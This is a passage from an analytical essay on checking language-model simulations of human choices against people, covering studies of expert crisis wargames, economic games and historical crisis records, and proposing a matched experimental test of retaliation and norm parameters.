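The main comparison with experts is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis in which a carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

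The teams first recommended rules of engagement, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they planned what to do next. The experimenters varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, writing out a whole team's discussion before choosing the team's actions.

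The models' responses to changes in the scenario matched the experts' fairly well. China's posture affected the choices of the experts and all three models, while the weapon's accuracy affected neither group. Crew training affected only GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of 21 individual actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts are weak evidence that GPT-3.5, the least capable model, behaves most like the experts, because a large difference can still be statistically insignificant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, this could happen with a gap of nearly 18 percentage points for an action that half the teams chose. The counts also weight every action equally, so they don't show how dangerous the mismatches are. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully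 automatically.

GPT-3.5 also fired on the vessels more often when the briefing included the president's three priorities, although one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. That priority came last, after protecting American lives and the carrier group, and the model may have given the earlier ones much more weight.

Lamparth and colleagues found that longer simulated discussions made the models more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggressiveness but moved their number of actions per game further from the human average. Tuning a simulation to match humans on one average can therefore worsen the match on another.

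They also calculated how often a team acted aggressively in the second move, depending on what it had done in the first.

| | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

About a third of the expert teams that started with restraint maintained it after the misfire, compared with about one in seven for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The margin of error on the experts' 65% is about 14 points, so GPT-4 may not have differed from them.

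The models could not reproduce differences between people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". They advise decision-makers to be cautious about replacing human advice with models.

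All three models are now outdated, and much of the later work has tested newer models without human participants. A new comparison with experts should use several wordings and repeated runs, because a model's decisions can change with the wording and from one run to the next, as Jensen and colleagues note. It should also let both sides concede, since experts who are losing might refuse to, as the models in Payne's games did.

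### Predicting what people will do

All these comparisons used existing data on human choices. A harder test is to build the agents on known results and then use them to predict new ones. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) started from a human experiment on punishment by bystanders. One player kept $10 instead of sharing it, and an observer could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A newcomer then decided how much money to entrust to the observer. People entrusted more to observers who had punished, and those observers returned more.

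The researchers added components to GPT-4o agents until they showed the same pattern. Without individual descriptions, every agent punished. Personas produced some variation, but the newcomers still trusted everyone about equally until the researchers also prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was.

Cross and colleagues counted a result as reproduced if it was statistically significant and had the same direction as in people, so a reproduced effect could still differ greatly in size. People entrusted punishers with 16.5 percentage points more of their money, compared with 9 points more for the agents. The agents' choices also varied far less. The money they sent to punishers had a standard deviation of about 13 points, compared with 37 for people.

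Relative to that narrow spread, the agents' effect was larger than the human one, at roughly 0.63 standard deviations against 0.44. A researcher who used the agents' effect to plan a human study would recruit about 40 people per group, but an 80% chance of detecting the human effect requires about 83.

The new prediction is that people punish less often when the punishment stays private. In the simulation, 64.8% of agents punished when others would learn of it and 48.9% when it stayed private. Cross and colleagues attribute the difference to reputation, and the punishment that still occurs in private to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. Running the same comparison with people would help to keep reputation out of δ and β, but Cross and colleagues have not yet done so, and the prediction remains untested.

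There is some reason to doubt that the agents would behave as people do. In a second experiment, on gossip and exclusion in groups, the same agents reproduced only three of six human effects. With a further prompt about long-term strategy, they reproduced most of the others, but their contributions under gossip alone stayed flat, whereas people's had fallen. If each new game needs a new component, success in one game is limited evidence that the agents will match people in another.

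Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested their predictions on people. They began with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The best request depends on how many steps ahead the other player thinks, so the researchers wrote ten prompts, most describing different depths of reasoning. They then found the mixture of prompts that best matched the choices of 108 students.

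They also built agents that each always pick the same number, to show how a good match can mislead. A suitable mixture of these agents reproduced the students' choices perfectly, but it matched people's choices less well than plain GPT-4o did on two variants of the game. The agents with different depths of reasoning came much closer to people's choices in both variants.

The researchers then defined a family of 883,320 related games, drew 1,500 at random and registered the agents' predictions before people played. After exclusions, 4,249 people had played 1,490 of the games. The table shows how many times more probability, on average, the agents gave to people's choices than each baseline did.

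| Baseline | Advantage of the agents |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 times |
| A standard model of players who think different numbers of steps ahead | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| An equal chance for every option | 1.22 times |

The hardest baseline to beat was treating all options as equally likely. On average, plain GPT-4o and both theories did worse than this, so a study that leaves out the comparison can make its agents look better than they are. The action that the agents considered most likely matched the actual choice of 24% of people, in games with roughly 5 to 20 options. This is a real success in games that the model had almost certainly never seen. But the players had no history with each other and no threats to answer, so the experiment is more useful as a template for studying crises than as evidence about them.

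Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, asked which descriptions of people help a model simulate their behaviour when the rules of a game change. They used records from public goods games, three-way bargaining and the money-request games. One model scored each record from 0 to 10 on traits from the research literature, citing evidence for each score. Another model then used the resulting profiles to play the games. They chose the traits that were most useful on one set of games and tested them on new people playing under new rules.

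In the table, 0 means no better than an uninformed guess and 100 means as close as two samples of people usually are to each other.

| Game | One trait | All traits | Best general-purpose persona | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65.5 | 62.5 | 18.6 | −1.0 |
| Bargaining | 77.5 | 53.1 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| Money requests | 73.5 | 70.8 | 37.1 | 12.2 |

The most useful trait in the public goods games was how sharply a person cut contributions after others had behaved badly. This resembles negative reciprocity, although cutting contributions also saves money. Adding all the other traits never clearly helped, and in bargaining it made the match worse. The scores are imprecise: the score of 65.5 has a 95% interval from 38 to 68. The best traits also changed when the researchers used different models.

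Profiles that worked in one kind of game often failed in another. The trait that worked best for money requests scored −68 in the public goods games, far worse than using no profile. Adding a description of human retaliation from a laboratory game to a crisis prompt could therefore make the agents behave less like people.

The money-request games also show that a simulation can roughly match the overall distribution of human choices while getting the choices in particular situations wrong. The one-trait profile brought the distribution of requests much closer to the human one. But when Na and colleagues compared each simulated request with what people chose under the same payoffs, the agents with no profile did better.

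### Historical crises as a check

Laboratory players never risk a war, so real crises are a natural place to look for evidence. The International Crisis Behavior project has written narratives of almost 500 crises since 1918. For *What is Escalation?* (2024), Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues used human coders and a language model to turn 475 of these narratives into sequences of threats, offers, attacks and other events. They then trained a statistical model to predict how many steps remained before each crisis ended.

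Some of the results contradict the usual labels. Battles and attacks tended to come shortly before the end of a crisis, whereas ultimatums and new military alliances preceded longer ones. Douglass and colleagues suggest that fighting may settle who would win, while a new alliance adds uncertainty. They stress that these are correlations. They also measure time in sentences of a narrative, so a crisis that a historian described at length counts as a long one.

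Researchers who compare such records with a simulation have to code each recorded action as one of the options on the simulation's menu. On Adl and Williams's menu, a raised alert, a mobilisation and a naval exercise would all count as military posturing, and an invasion would have no equivalent. A coder could drop the invasions or count them as posturing, and the historical escalation rate would depend on that decision.

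The labels also depend on which state's perspective the coder takes. In the categories that Douglass and colleagues use, joining a war on another state's behalf counts as cooperative. That is correct for the ally, but κ should be −1 for the opposing state.

Leaders' choices are also a selected sample, because states choose which disputes to enter. Suppose half of all possible targets would resist a threat and half would yield, and a coercer recognises and avoids four in five of those that would resist. Out of 100 possible targets, it threatens the 50 that would yield and 10 that would resist, so targets resist in 17% of recorded cases. In a simulation that assigns threats at random, 50% would resist, and the agents would seem far too vengeful even though they behave exactly like the real targets.

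Selection can also raise the recorded resistance rate. If half of the targets that yield do so quietly, before anyone would call the dispute a crisis, the record contains 25 that yielded and 10 that resisted, and the resistance rate rises to 29%. Nobody can correct the record with confidence without knowing how many threats were avoided or settled quietly. Famous cases pose a further problem because a model may have memorised how they ended.

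History is still useful for loose checks. In the historical narratives, accusations, demands and threats tend to come early, and offers and acceptances late. States in real crises also sometimes withdraw, surrender or cede territory, so a simulation in which nobody ever concedes, however badly they are losing, is missing part of how states behave.

### Which people to compare with

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Members of the public are suitable for a claim about public support for retaliation, and officials with crisis experience for a claim about what a ministry would advise. Students are easier to recruit, but a simulation that matches students won't necessarily match ministers. The experts in the Taiwan Strait game leaned towards an American perspective, so they would be a doubtful standard for a model playing China.

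Even in simple games, one group's choices can poorly predict another's. When Manning and Horton gave online workers close variants of the money-request games, they chose noticeably differently from the original students. In two of these games, the agents predicted the workers' choices better than the students' choices did. The variants also used different number ranges and a different currency, so the change in population may not explain the whole difference.

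Governments decide in groups, and a group may be calmer or angrier than its members. If the simulation gives each state one agent, the builder has to decide whether that agent stands for a leader or a cabinet, and recruit individuals or teams to match for the human comparison.

One objection is that none of this matters for advisers, because a model that advises a government shouldn't copy human retaliation. People sometimes take revenge even when the consequences are terrible, and a government is unlikely to want advice to do the same. This is a good argument against using human behaviour as a target for an adviser's own recommendations. An adviser can still recommend retaliation as a deterrent, which requires no β.

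The adviser still needs to predict how people retaliate. If it assumes that a rival cares only about material losses, it will recommend threats that provoke a fight. So a model might reasonably have a β near zero in its own choices and still need an accurate estimate of people's β. Researchers can test its choices and its predictions separately by asking in some runs what it would do, and in others what people in that role will do.

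A model that plays the rival in a wargame should retaliate about as often as the real rival would, even when retaliating is unwise, because a calmer opponent would teach the human players that it is safe to threaten the rival.

### A matched test of δ and β

In a matched test, people and models would play the same game. Researchers would fit the same payoff function to both and finalize their predictions before the last people play.

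1. Write one set of materials. People and models get the same roles, history, menus and wording, and nobody chooses for both sides. In any scenario with several rounds, both see the results of one round before they play the next.

2. Measure δ with a threat that cannot provoke a reply. The coercer chooses between an offer and a threat that brings between 1 and 6 points more, and the target has to yield. In half the scenarios, a treaty that earlier governments signed forbids the threat. The player has promised nothing, which keeps the commitment weight η out of the result. If the treaty reduces threats as much as taking away 2 points of gain would, δ/α is 2.

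3. Measure β with a decision that ends the game, so that resisting cannot deter anything. The target accepts the coercer's terms or pays to resist them. Vary the target's cost and the coercer's loss separately, and let a random device impose the same terms in some scenarios. Other scenarios can cross a broken treaty with intent, as in the gas dispute.

4. Recruit two separate groups from the population that the claim is about, and pay people according to their points. Agreement between the groups shows how well even a very good simulation could do.

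5. Run a parameter recovery test at the planned sample size, then fit the payoff function to the people and to each model with the same method and limits. Let λ differ between them and compare the ratios δ/α and β/α. Estimate the spread among people as well, since 100 runs of one model are not 100 different people.

6. Keep some scenarios back. A few should only change the payoffs, and others should add an observer or a third option. Before anyone plays them, publish the predictions along with the model version, prompts, number of runs, rules for excluding data and the score that would count as success.

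7. Score each prediction by the probability it gave to what people chose in that scenario, without pooling the scenarios. Compare the result with an equal chance for every option, with people's overall frequencies in the earlier scenarios, and with a payoff function that has only the material term.

Suppose the earlier scenarios give a β/α of 0.4 for people and 0.1 for a model, with α and λ both equal to 1. In a new scenario, resisting leaves the target 1 point worse off than accepting would, and the coercer 5 points worse off. For people, resisting is worth 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1 point more than accepting, which implies that 73% will resist. For the model, resisting is worth 0.5 points less than accepting, which implies 38%. If about 70% of the people then resist, the human estimate has correctly predicted behaviour in a new scenario, and the model is a poor substitute for people.

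The number of people limits the precision of the comparison, because model runs are easy to add. Suppose a treaty breach raises resistance from 20% to 50% in people but only from 20% to 35% in a model. With enough model runs to make their random error negligible, a study would need about 143 people per condition, each deciding once, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference between these effects. With 48 expert teams split between the two conditions, the margin of error on the human effect alone would be about 26 points either way. A study of officials would therefore need many decisions from each team, or it could detect only large differences.

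In separate runs, the models should also forecast what people will choose, and those forecasts should go into the published predictions. A model might retaliate far less than people do when it plays the target, yet forecast their retaliation accurately. A ministry could then use it to predict how a rival would react, but shouldn't use it to play the rival in a simulation.
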